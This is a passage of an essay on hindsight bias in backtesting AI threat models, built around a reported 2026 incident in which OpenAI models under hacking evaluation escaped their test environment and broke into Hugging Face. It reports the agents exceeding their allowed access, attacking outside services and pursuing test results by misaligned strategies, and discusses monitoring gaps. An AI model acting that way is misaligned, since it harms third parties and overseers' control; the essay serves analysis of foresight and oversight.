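# Hindsight Bias in Backtesting AI Threat Models Against Later Incidents

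## What backtesting a threat model means

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Researchers, companies and governments had spent years writing threat models, documents that describe how AI systems might cause harm, and rehearsing some of the scenarios in exercises. After an incident like this one, people go back to those documents to see which ones described it in advance. Backtesting means checking old threat models, or the methods behind them, against later events. The term comes from finance, where traders test a strategy on past prices. People tend to judge the old threat models too generously, because they already know what happened and a loosely worded scenario can fit many events.

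### The break-in at Hugging Face

The models were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that did most of the damage. Both ran as agents, carrying out long chains of actions without a person directing each step.

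OpenAI's technical report dates the start of the relevant activity to 8 July, when agents reached the public internet, and the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. Other accounts date the start of the attack to 9 July, including *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), which bases its timeline on Hugging Face's findings. That day, an agent took over an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and the application became a base for the rest of the attack.

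Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It had a log of more than 17,000 events and knew that an autonomous agent system was behind the intrusion, but neither it nor OpenAI yet knew whose model it was. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether OpenAI was also a victim. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on its own network. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in the investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI made its responsibility public on 21 July and published its technical report on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*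 (2026) came out the same day as the technical report, after two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

By 23 July the Associated Press was describing a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had warned for years that AI could escape human control, in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026). The article also reported a sceptical view that the outcome should not have surprised anyone much, because people at OpenAI had chosen to turn safeguards off. Both camps found the event unsurprising once it had happened, though they agree on little else.

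### The terms

A threat model is a written account of who or what could cause a harm, by what route and under what conditions. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines threat modelling as the process of finding vulnerabilities in an AI system and anticipating how it could cause harm; a threat model is the written result of that process. For example, a threat model might explain how an AI model under evaluation, with its safeguards reduced, could reach the internet and attack an outside company to pass its test. "AI could hack companies" would hardly be a threat model, since it includes a culprit and a harm but no route or conditions.

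Exercise output is what the participants in a workshop, tabletop exercise or threat-modelling session produce, as distinct from the scenario the organisers give them. Suppose the organisers start by announcing that a model has escaped from its test environment, and a participant then suggests that it will target a site that hosts datasets. Only the suggestion is exercise output, although a summary written afterwards may well not distinguish it from the escape.

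"Incident" has no settled meaning. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions and finds that they differ on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes alleged harms and near harms. The OECD requires that harm occur, as does the EU AI Act for its narrower category of "serious incident". California's SB 53 counts loss of control of a model as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it falls outside that clause, but it easily fits the database's definition. A broad definition is more useful for a backtest, so here an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. An agent that reached the internet and stopped there would count. A threat model that described such a near miss was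 partly right, and requiring injury would exclude that evidence.

A prediction is a statement, made before an event, about what will happen or how likely it is. For example, a June 2026 note giving a 10 per cent chance that a model under test would break into another company by December would have been a prediction. Most threat models are not predictions, because they describe what could happen without giving a probability or a date. That makes them hard to prove wrong, and should also limit the credit they get for being right.

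A retrodiction derives a past event from a theory or method after the event is known. In the standard example, Einstein's general relativity accounted for a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades earlier. Retrodiction can be good evidence, and it was in this case because the theory had no setting that Einstein could adjust to get the right number. Users of a threat-modelling method, however, can choose which actors to consider, which assets to protect and when to stop, so deriving a known incident is weak evidence that the method works.

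A backtest tests a method on events that have already happened. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's disclosure, is an informal example. It compared earlier measurements of models' hacking skill with the incident and concluded that the measurements had pointed to the capability, but that the exact details would have been hard to predict. A backtest can use claims from documents dated before the event, so that only the scoring happens afterwards. Alternatively, the tester can run the method again today, in which case all its results are retrodictions, meaning claims about an event made after it happened.

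### Why people run backtests, and what they ask

How much hindsight is acceptable in a backtest depends on its purpose. A company that can afford only one way of finding hazards, such as a series of workshops or a formal analysis of how its systems interact, wants to know which would have served it better. A legislator wants to know which experts to trust. In the days after the break-in, that meant choosing between the views of Nate Soares and John Thickstun. Soares, the director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the Associated Press that the incident was a warning shot against making models smarter. Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, observed that stories of dangerous models help OpenAI raise money. Hindsight spoils the result for both the company and the legislator, because the method or expert they choose will have to anticipate the next incident without it.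 A security team that only wants to find gaps in its own list of scenarios can use all the hindsight it likes, because a missing scenario is a gap however the team noticed it.

"Did anyone see it coming?" combines three questions. The first is whether a document from before July 2026 described such an event. A reader can settle this given the text, its date and a rule for what counts as a description. The second is whether a method would have found the event if someone had applied it. No one can settle this by reading, because the analysis does not exist, and anyone who does it now knows the outcome. The third is whether someone should have acted. This concerns duty as much as foresight, and the answer depends on what people knew at the time, how many similar warnings had been false alarms, and what they would have lost by stopping.

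OpenAI has made a claim of the "would have found it" kind. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring system it had deployed by August, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI also says in the post that, while reviewing the incident, it used what it learned to improve its monitor's ability to catch these kinds of behaviour. To the extent that the deployed system shares those improvements, the result is good evidence that it would catch a repeat, but much weaker evidence that a monitor built in June, before the incident, would have caught the original. OpenAI had such monitors before July, covering many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations.

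Judging whether someone should have acted requires evidence about people. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. The post acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report of the same date has almost the same sentence but replaces "should" with "could", which acknowledges that an earlier response was possible without admitting a failing. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), took the harsher reading and reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

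A month later, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relayed a *New York Times* investigation. According to the investigation, two employees had written to top executives months before the break-in that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing, and the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly to keep the releases on time. If the account is right, it is a strong reason to think that someone should have acted. It is only weak evidence that someone had described the event in advance, because the employees were reportedly worried about weak monitoring, which could have led to many different accidents.

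A company might also have a threat model that describes an incident exactly, but lists it as item 340 of 500, with no reason to act on it before the other 499. And even if a method would have found the route, that doesn't show that people who had never heard of the method were at fault. A tester who establishes one of these conclusions and reports another has overstated the result, even if every step was careful.

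### The parts of a backtest

Every backtest, formal or not, has five parts. Informal ones tend to leave some of them unstated, which makes the errors harder to spot.

1. **The record** is the set of documents or exercise outputs under test, in the versions that existed before the incident. For the Hugging Face case that means text that someone can show to be older than July 2026, with whatever the organisers of an exercise supplied taken out. The error here is to work from memory or from a later edition, and so to credit the authors with things they added or began to stress only after the event.

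2. **The incidents** are the events against which the tester checks the record. Even a single incident needs a boundary and a description. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem when one AI incident ends and another begins, and the summer of 2026 shows why: agents reached the internet in May, broke into Hugging Face in July, used exposed accounts on four other services along the way, and then turned on OpenAI's own research network. That could be one incident or several. The description moved as well. In July OpenAI reported that the models had been after the answers to their test. By August it had found that most of the agents already had the answers, and that many kept attacking because they believed, wrongly, that the grader would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* records a further shift, from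 seeing the event primarily as a security problem to seeing it as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies, that is, ones at odds with what their developers intended. The error is to pick the incident, or the version of it, that a favoured document happens to fit, and to leave out the ones it missed.

3. **The matching rule** decides whether a scenario counts as having described an incident. A great deal turns on how much detail it demands. Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* opens by calling the models' methods something "nobody anticipated", and a sentence later likens the event to scenarios that safety researchers had spent years warning about. Both can be true, the first under a rule that asks for the route and the second under a rule that asks only for an escape and an attack. The error is to write the rule after reading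 about the incident, when it is easy to make it just loose enough for the document to pass.

4. **The judge** is the person or AI model that applies the rule to the text. Two judges with the same rule may still disagree, because somebody has to decide whether "an external platform" in an old scenario covers a company like Hugging Face. The error is to use a judge who knows the outcome, since knowing it makes an event look more predictable than it was.

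5. **The comparison with chance** sets the number of matches against the chance match rate, which is how often a set of scenarios would match an incident under the same rule if its authors had no special foresight. A report with 200 scenarios about AI and computer security was likely to contain something resembling the break-in whoever wrote it. The error is to skip this step and count every match as foresight.

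## How knowing the outcome changes the judge

Anyone who scores an old threat model against the Hugging Face break-in already knows that the break-in happened. Psychologists have spent fifty years measuring how such knowledge affects judgement. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning how it turned out. It differs from outcome bias, which is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result. If two companies ran the same test with the same safeguards off and only one caused a break-in, outcome bias would make that company's decision look worse.

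### Fischhoff's experiments

The classic experiments come from Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. It included points in favour of each side. For example, the Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were fighting in mountains that suited their raids. The students then gave probabilities, totalling 100 per cent, for four possible outcomes.

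One group of students read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage plus a final sentence stating how the war had ended, with a different ending for each group. The British won, so three of the four endings were false. Students who read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 per cent on average, compared with 57.2 per cent among those who read that the British had won. For a Gurkha victory, the averages were 21.3 per cent among students who read no ending and 38.4 per cent among those who read, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won.

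Fischhoff then ran two variations on new students. In one, all the students read an ending, and he asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. In the other, he asked students to guess the answers of other students who had not read an ending, and he compared the guesses of those who had read one with the guesses of those who had not. Neither request did much to reduce the effect of knowing the ending.

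| What the students had to estimate | Average rise for the outcome they had read | Outcomes that rose |
|---|---|---|
| How likely each outcome was | 10.8 points | 24 of 24 |
| What they would have said without knowing | 9.2 points | 13 of 16 |
| What other students, who did not know, had said | 8.7 points | 14 of 16 |

Fischhoff called this effect creeping determinism, in which a known outcome comes to look inevitable without the judge noticing the change. But in the first experiment, only 2.1 per cent of the students who had read an ending gave it a probability of 100 per cent. So a judge may believe that things could have gone differently and still overestimate how likely the actual outcome was.

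The last row of the table is the closest to a backtest. To decide whether a threat model from 2025 pointed clearly to the break-in, a judge has to estimate what a reader in 2025 would have concluded from it. Fischhoff's students had the same kind of task, and they overestimated how well readers who didn't know the outcome could have predicted it.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

In a related study, which Fischhoff summarises in the same paper, he and Ruth Beyth tested people who, unlike those students, had made forecasts of their own. On the eve of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, these people estimated the probability of various events, such as Nixon meeting Mao or visiting Lenin's tomb. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates and said which events they believed had happened.

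When the forecasters recalled their forecasts, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they thought had happened and underestimated those they had given to the rest. This hid their mistakes. Too many of the events they had originally rated as very unlikely took place, but almost none of the events they remembered rating that way did. Anyone relying on their memory would have concluded that the forecasts needed no correction.

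Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, treat this distortion of memory as one of three components of hindsight bias. The other two are impressions of inevitability ("it was bound to happen") and foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"). Participants rated how far the circumstances had determined the outcome, as a measure of inevitability, and whether they had known how things would turn out, as a measure of foreseeability.

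The components of hindsight bias can vary separately. Groß and Bayen played everyday stories with good or bad endings to 46 younger and 45 older adults. The older adults' memories of what they had expected moved further towards the endings, but the two groups did not differ in how inevitable or foreseeable the endings seemed. In other experiments they review, bad news changed impressions of inevitability and foreseeability in ways that could spare people blame or disappointment. People who imagined losing money on a risky share purchase rated the loss as less foreseeable afterwards than before, and people who had missed an attractive deal came to see the failure as more inevitable. Groß and Bayen note that the evidence for a self-protective motive is mixed.

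Someone rereading an old threat model can make all three mistakes. Its author may remember ranking "a model under test attacks an outside company" near the top, when the document ranked it fortieth. A reader may decide that a break-in was bound to happen once OpenAI had left off its usual safeguards, although the agents could have stopped after reaching the internet. The reader may also feel that the document had made the break-in predictable. Checking the original text corrects the first mistake at once but does little about the other two, because the reader already knows the outcome.

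The two reactions that the Associated Press reported in July show why the difference between foreseeable and inevitable matters. The phrase "told-you-so moment" implied that the outcome was foreseeable. The sceptics' reply, that the outcome was unsurprising with safeguards off, was closer to saying it was inevitable. They could be right even if no researcher had foreseen it.

Judges' personal stake in the outcome may also affect their hindsight bias. *Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes* (Li, Guo and Hwang, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which business students showed hindsight bias about their own successes but not about their own failures. By analogy, people who wrote a threat model would tend to overrate how foreseeable the break-in was, and staff at the company responsible would tend to underrate it. Averaging the two groups' estimates would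 not necessarily cancel the errors, because they may differ in size.

### How the outcome selects the facts

Fischhoff also asked his students to rate, from 1 to 7, how relevant each statement in the passage was to the outcome. One statement was that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read that the British won gave it 5.78 on average, compared with 4.28 for those who had read no ending and 4.11 for those who had read that the Gurkhas won. To a reader who knows the British won, the statement describes an army learning how to win. Students asked to ignore the ending showed a similar pattern, so they apparently believed they would have spotted the important facts without knowing it.

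Knowing the outcome can also change which paragraph of a threat model seems most important. Suppose a threat model from 2025 has thirty paragraphs, including one on test environments with loose network access and others on stolen model weights, bribed employees and poisoned training data. Someone reading it after July 2026 would take the paragraph on network access as the central warning. If thieves had stolen a model's weights instead, the same reader would have chosen the paragraph on stolen weights.

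Warning signs also seem clearer once the outcome is known. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the American failure to anticipate Pearl Harbor, as saying that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". An OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, and this now looks like such a signal. To find out how clear it was at the time, an investigator would need the other alerts the team was dealing with, including those that turned out not to matter.

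Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that people immediately combine the outcome with everything else they know about the event, and then can't easily separate it out. He also suggests that they may reason backwards from the result and so miss the wrong turns, like someone solving a maze from the exit. According to later work by Groß and Bayen, an outcome seems more inevitable when people have a meaningful explanation for it. This is a problem for backtests of AI incidents, because the best-informed judges will have read detailed explanations. OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation, for example, both help readers see how one step of the break-in led to the next.

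Learning many facts may also distort people's memory of their earlier guesses. In *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias*, Kaida and Kaida (2023) had 63 people answer numerical questions and then memorise the correct answers. One group memorised 20 answers and the other memorised 50. Hours later, the group that had memorised 50 misremembered their own guesses more on the 20 questions both groups had seen. This was a small pilot study on trivia, so it is only weak evidence about what happens to someone who studies an incident closely.

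*From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) measured how much hindsight helps in choosing medical evidence, using ten language models that diagnosed patients from a limited amount of it. It reports that models which had to request evidence as they went along reached the right diagnosis in 33.1 per cent of cases after three requests. With the same amount of evidence picked in hindsight, they were right in 73.5 per cent. Allowing twelve requests narrowed the gap to 52.5 against 77.3 per cent. The people who wrote and read threat models in 2025 also had to pick out the relevant facts without hindsight, a step that someone who starts from the relevant paragraph skips.

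### How large the effect is

Psychologists often express such effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's 1991 meta-analysis pooled the earlier experiments and found an average correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35. In 2004 Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies and found a *d* of 0.39. If judges' answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.39 means that a judge who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a judge who doesn't about 61 times in 100, where 50 would mean no bias.

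Recent attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have found effects of different sizes. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a public atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the "as if you did not know" experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found an effect size (*d*) of 0.60. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, they also repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff and found a *d* of 0.40.

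The other two attempts to replicate Fischhoff's 1975 experiments failed. In one of them, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome. Their pooled effect across all comparisons was only *d* = 0.12. The two failed replications have similar titles and both also looked at depressive symptoms, so they may not be fully independent. Still, a backtester should not subtract a standard ten points from every judge's score as though the effect were constant.

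The bias can also be small outside the laboratory. Li and colleagues asked 84 university footballers before a match how confident they were that their team would win, then asked them four days later to recall their answer. Winners remembered being about one point more confident than they had been. Losers who had played remembered being about three points less confident, and losers who had stayed on the bench recalled nearly the same figure they had given.

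Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, measured the effect within the same people. Each of 90 participants read two fictional scenarios, each with two possible outcomes, such as a chemical treatment that might strengthen or weaken a hurricane. For one scenario, they estimated the probability of each outcome, read which had occurred, and then estimated again as if they did not know. Their average estimate for the reported outcome rose from 49.8 to 62.8 per cent (*d* = 0.52). The more usual method compares people who know the outcome when they first judge a scenario with people who do not. Their averages were 58.9 and 49.8 per cent respectively (*d* = 0.36).

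A shift of ten points matters most when a judge must give a yes-or-no verdict. In 1995 Kamin and Rachlinski asked some people to judge in advance whether a city should take precautions against a flood, and others to judge after a flood whether the city had been negligent not to take them. Three quarters of those judging in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precautions, but more than half of those judging afterward found the city negligent for not taking them.

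Courts face the same problem. Bernstein and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, give the example of the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed about 300 people in Italy in 2009. In 2012 a court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison over their failure to warn the public. Bernstein and colleagues argue that the court expected the group to have known more than it did. An appeal court later cleared the scientists.

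A backtest usually ends in a yes-or-no verdict on whether the document described the incident. If an old scenario is a borderline match, a small change in how obvious the incident seems may turn a miss into a hit.

### When an upward revision is right

Learning the outcome should still change some estimates, because an event that happened was probably more likely, on average, than one that did not. Fischhoff accepted this and gave an example. Suppose a judge has seen four wars just like the one in Nepal, and the Gurkhas won two of them. On learning that they won a fifth war, the judge can reasonably raise the chance of a Gurkha victory from 50 to 60 per cent, going by the tally alone. That is about the average rise in Fischhoff's first experiment. If the Gurkhas had won twenty of forty earlier wars, one more win would raise the figure only to about 51 per cent. How far the judge should revise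 the estimate therefore depends on how much experience the judge already had. By July 2026 there had been few break-ins by AI models under test, so a large increase in the estimated chance of another was reasonable.

The essay *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* extends the reply to memory. People are often unsure what probability they gave an event, or would have given it. If they think their judgement is any good, the fact that the event happened is evidence that the probability was high. For example, suppose someone thinks an earlier estimate was either 20 or 60 per cent and has no idea which. The average is 40. If estimates of 60 per cent come true three times as often as estimates of 20 per cent, then after the event the odds are three to one that the estimate was 60, and the average rises to 50. In general, if *X* is the uncertain earlier estimate and the person's estimates are well calibrated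 (events they rate at 60 per cent happen 60 per cent of the time), then:

E(*X* | the event happened) = E(*X*) + Var(*X*) / E(*X*)

The correct rise is the variance, a measure of how unsure the person is about the earlier estimate, divided by its average.

This formula can be used to estimate how much of the experimental effect could be justified if the reply is right. Fischhoff's experiments had four possible outcomes whose probabilities summed to 100 per cent, so the average was 25 per cent. A rise of 9.2 points would be correct if students were unsure, by about 15 points either way, what probability they would have given without knowing the outcome. That much uncertainty is plausible after reading a short passage about an unfamiliar war.

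The rational account explains Salmen and colleagues' experiment less well. Participants raised their answers by 13 points immediately after first giving them. The formula would justify that only if they were unsure, by about 25 points, of a number they had just typed. In a follow-up two weeks later, people who said they remembered their earlier answers exactly rated the true outcomes higher than did people who only recognised the scenarios. On the rational account, the outcome should influence people less when they are surer of their memory, although some of these people may have accurately remembered answers that were already biased.

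In a backtest, the easiest way to separate learning from bias is to ask what the judge is estimating. A judge estimating how likely another break-in is should use the outcome as evidence. The outcome is irrelevant to what a document from 2025 said, because the judge can still read the text. It is harder to estimate what a reader in 2025 would have concluded from that text. Some revision of that estimate may be right once the outcome is known, but readers who do not know the outcome would give a better answer than any formula.

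Asking the judge what the incident taught them also helps. One lesson was that agents may keep attacking even after they have the test answers. That is a good reason to worry more about the next test, but not a reason to credit a 2025 document that did not mention it. If a judge can point only to old facts that now seem more important, bias is the more likely explanation.

Real learning should improve judgements about new cases as well. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 experiment by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur in which people's memories of their estimates shifted even when the correct values they had learned were for other items of the same kind. The shift went along with better estimates for new items. Hindsight bias was apparently a side effect of useful learning in that case, though people still misremembered what they had thought before.

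Some signs of hindsight bias appear in how people write about an incident. *BAIT* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether language models can find triggers of cognitive bias in news stories. Its triggers for hindsight bias include phrases such as "it was inevitable" and mentions of early warnings that omit how uncertain they were at the time. Under this standard, a text that concludes the critics were right is not biased if it also reports that experts disagreed beforehand.

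### Which remedies work

Warning judges to "beware of hindsight" does little to prevent the bias. Li and colleagues cite a study of Super Bowl spectators who had learned about hindsight bias and showed it anyway. Salmen and colleagues explained the bias to all their participants before they began, and still got the results above. Kamin and Rachlinski tried a procedure meant to reduce the bias in a third group, but that group's verdicts did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary hindsight group.

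Asking people how things could have gone otherwise has worked better. In 1988 Arkes and colleagues reduced the bias among neuropsychologists by asking them to give a reason for each possible diagnosis, including the wrong ones. Whoever runs a backtest could similarly ask the judge, before scoring, how the same test at OpenAI might have ended without a break-in, and which paragraph of the threat model would then have looked important.

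Thinking of more alternatives does not always reduce hindsight bias, however. Li and colleagues report Sanna and Schwarz's finding that football spectators who came up with more alternative outcomes showed more hindsight bias than those who came up with fewer. The usual explanation is that alternatives become harder to think of after the first one or two, and people take the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome was the only plausible one. Requiring a judge to list ten alternative histories could therefore produce more bias than requiring two.

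Good notes help with the memory component. Kaida and Kaida cite earlier studies in which people distorted their guesses less if they remembered their reasons, or if researchers paid them to remember accurately. Threat modelers can therefore protect themselves by recording both a scenario's ranking and their reasons for it.

In the reverse half of Salmen and colleagues' experiment, participants read the outcome of their other scenario first and gave it 58.9 per cent on average, although they had been told to answer as if they did not know it. When they judged the same scenario again on a page that left the outcome out, the average fell to 49.2 per cent, almost the same as for people who had never known it. Salmen and colleagues think that participants had taken the prominent outcome as a hint that the experimenter wanted them to use it, and that removing it from the page removed the hint.

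If that is right, a judge who has read about the break-in may still be able to give a fairly unbiased opinion, provided the scoring form doesn't mention it. However, the scenarios were short and fictional, and each had only two outcomes, so people who gave each outcome an even chance would also have averaged about 50 per cent. A judge who has followed the Hugging Face story for months has far more to disregard. Where possible, choosing judges who don't know the outcome and keeping it from them avoids relying on anyone's ability to disregard it.

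The order of judgements had a lasting effect. Two weeks later, 64 of the participants judged the scenarios again without being shown an outcome. Those who had last judged them with the outcome in view averaged 63.2 per cent, against 54.2 per cent for those who had last judged them without it. A panel should therefore avoid starting with a discussion of how well an old document fits the incident, because its members may carry that first impression into the formal scoring.

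### Language models as judges

A backtester with hundreds of documents to score may well use a language model as the judge. The evidence on whether such models have hindsight bias is recent and mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested models on 90 everyday situations, each with two possible continuations. Models first estimated how likely a continuation was. In separate runs, Jhang told them the continuation had happened and asked them to ignore this and predict from the situation alone.

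Human judges who know the outcome would be expected to shift their estimates towards it. The estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash shifted away from it. The shifts were small, with lower statistical bounds of 0.3 to 2.4 points, depending on the model. Jhang designed the test to detect the human pattern, so the reversal is a descriptive finding and needs its own test. One possible reason is that the models overcorrect when told to ignore something. When Jhang left out that instruction but still asked for a prediction in retrospect, estimates were 3.9 points higher for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.9 points higher for Gemini 3.8 Flash on its high setting. The items are publicly available, so they may also have been in the models' training data. A judge that overcorrects would give old threat models too little credit.

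Models may show hindsight bias when the material is longer and messier. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues in which models comparing clinical timelines shifted their judgements in a way consistent with that bias. This result may be the better guide, because scoring a threat model is more like reading a patient's history than completing a two-line story.

Some researchers already give model judges the outcome. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate the decisions of medical AI systems for validity and possible harm. They gave the judge each patient's final diagnosis because this helps to reveal risks that the systems missed. To limit hindsight bias, they instructed it to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time, accept other defensible choices, and not penalise a system for missing a diagnosis that the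 evidence did not yet support. The judge could rate harm as moderate or severe only if there was a credible consequence for the patient.

These rules are sensible, and a backtester could adapt them. But the doctors who checked the model's ratings also knew the final diagnosis, so they and the model might be biased in the same direction. Their agreement therefore can't show that the rules worked. Testing the rules would require some judges who did not know the diagnosis.

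Research on a related bias gives another reason not to rely on the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which model judges saw the score given to an earlier version of the work. The researchers tried an explicit warning and step-by-step reasoning on one combination of model and task, and neither reduced the anchoring effect. A backtester should keep both earlier verdicts on a threat model and news stories calling it prophetic out of the judge's prompt.

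Hindsight bias is easier to measure in a model than in a person, because each run can start afresh. The backtester can give the same judge the same document and the same description of the break-in many times, presenting the break-in as a real event in half the runs and as one of several possibilities in the other half, and then compare the scores. This only works if the model does not already know about the break-in from its training. Telling it to ignore what it knows is unreliable. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that models instructed to reason as of an earlier date often drew on later events anyway. It is safer to use a model whose training data ends before July 2026.

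## How vague scenarios come to fit later events

Even a judge who has never heard of the incident needs a rule for deciding whether a scenario matches it, and a loose rule can inflate the number of matches as much as hindsight can. Few people who write threat models specify what would count as a match, so someone has to decide afterwards. That person has at least five choices, any of which can turn a miss into a hit: how abstractly to describe the incident, how long a time window to allow, which details count, whether partial fits count, and which of a document's many scenarios to quote.

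### Loose and strict readings of a 2018 report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. Its 26 authors drew on a 2017 workshop at Oxford. The report contains 19 short scenarios, grouped under digital, physical and political security, and four fictional stories. The authors warned that the scenarios were not "definitive forecasts" and that some might never happen, so anyone who loosely matches a scenario to a later incident is responsible for the error.

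In the hacking scenario by Brundage and colleagues, AI works "autonomously or in concert with humans" to pick targets, avoid detection and respond creatively when a target changes its behaviour. The Hugging Face break-in fits this scenario if it is described as "AI hacked a company". It fits much less well if it is described as "models under test, with some safeguards off, attacked an outside company to do well on the test", because the scenario doesn't include a test. The report's scope also weakens the match, because it covers only people or organisations that use AI "with an aim to undermine the security of another individual, organisation or collective", and OpenAI had no such aim. The report leaves unintended harm to other researchers. But a note in it defines malicious use "loosely", as any practice intended to compromise security, and someone defending the match could argue that the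 agents did intend to break in. Whether the scenario fits then depends on whether an AI model's intentions count, a question nobody had to settle in 2018.

The same scenario sets no date by which it could be proved wrong. It suggests that AI hacking tools may outperform humans "ultimately (though perhaps not for some time)". But the report covers only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, so on a strict reading the deadline was February 2023, more than three years before the break-in. One forecast in the report does have a date. In a survey of people at the 2017 Black Hat security conference, 62 per cent expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. Even that forecast would be hard to score because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, an outsider often can't distinguish AI from human labour or simple automation.

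Deciding which details count is harder. In another of the 2018 scenarios, people make highly realistic videos of "state leaders seeming to make inflammatory comments they never actually made". *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) mentions a fake video that showed the US congressman Rob Wittman endorsing military support for a Taiwanese party ahead of the 2024 election. As in the scenario, the video showed a politician making remarks he never made. But a congressman is not a state leader, the endorsement may not have been inflammatory, and the five years had passed. Whether a reader scores the scenario as a hit depends on whether they care more about the technique or the speaker.

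The fictional stories have so much detail that anyone matching them to later events has to ignore some of it. In one story, criminal groups in eastern Europe use AI to find software flaws, infect hundreds of millions of devices, and demand €300 in bitcoin from each victim. Ignoring the exact ransom is reasonable. But someone who also ignores the region, the scale and the use of AI is left with "criminals used ransomware", which was already common in 2018.

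If scorers count partial fits, a report can get credit for an event that none of its scenarios describes. In the scenario on denial of service, "a massive crowd of autonomous agents overwhelms an online service". A group of agents attacked an online service in July 2026, but they broke into it rather than overwhelming it, so a generous scorer might award half a point. The scenarios on finding software vulnerabilities and on hacking might each get another half point. The report would then score one and a half points for the event, even though its stated scope excludes accidents.

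The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own forecasts, shows how much partial credit can matter. It counts 33 of the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. Its success rate is 48 per cent if partial hits earn nothing, 57 per cent if they earn half a point and 67 per cent if they earn a full point. Full hits can be loose too. The report forecast that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier on "a major leaderboard", and scored this as a hit because the Chinese model Kimi K3 came first on a leaderboard for web development, though it noted that this was not an overall lead.

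The last choice is which passage to quote. On a single page, Brundage and colleagues write that "it will not be surprising if AI systems soon become competent" at more security tasks, and then that "we should not necessarily expect to see significant near-term progress" on any given task. The two statements are consistent, and including both was sensible, but a reader will remember the first after a surprising advance and the second after a few disappointing years. Someone determined to find a match could even quote the paragraph that explains what the report does not cover. There, Brundage and colleagues exclude the danger that competing groups will neglect AI safety in a race, but call such threats "real, important, and urgent". That looks like a warning about July 2026 when read beside the later reports that OpenAI's executives had hurried the tests to keep releases on time.

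### The arithmetic of many scenarios

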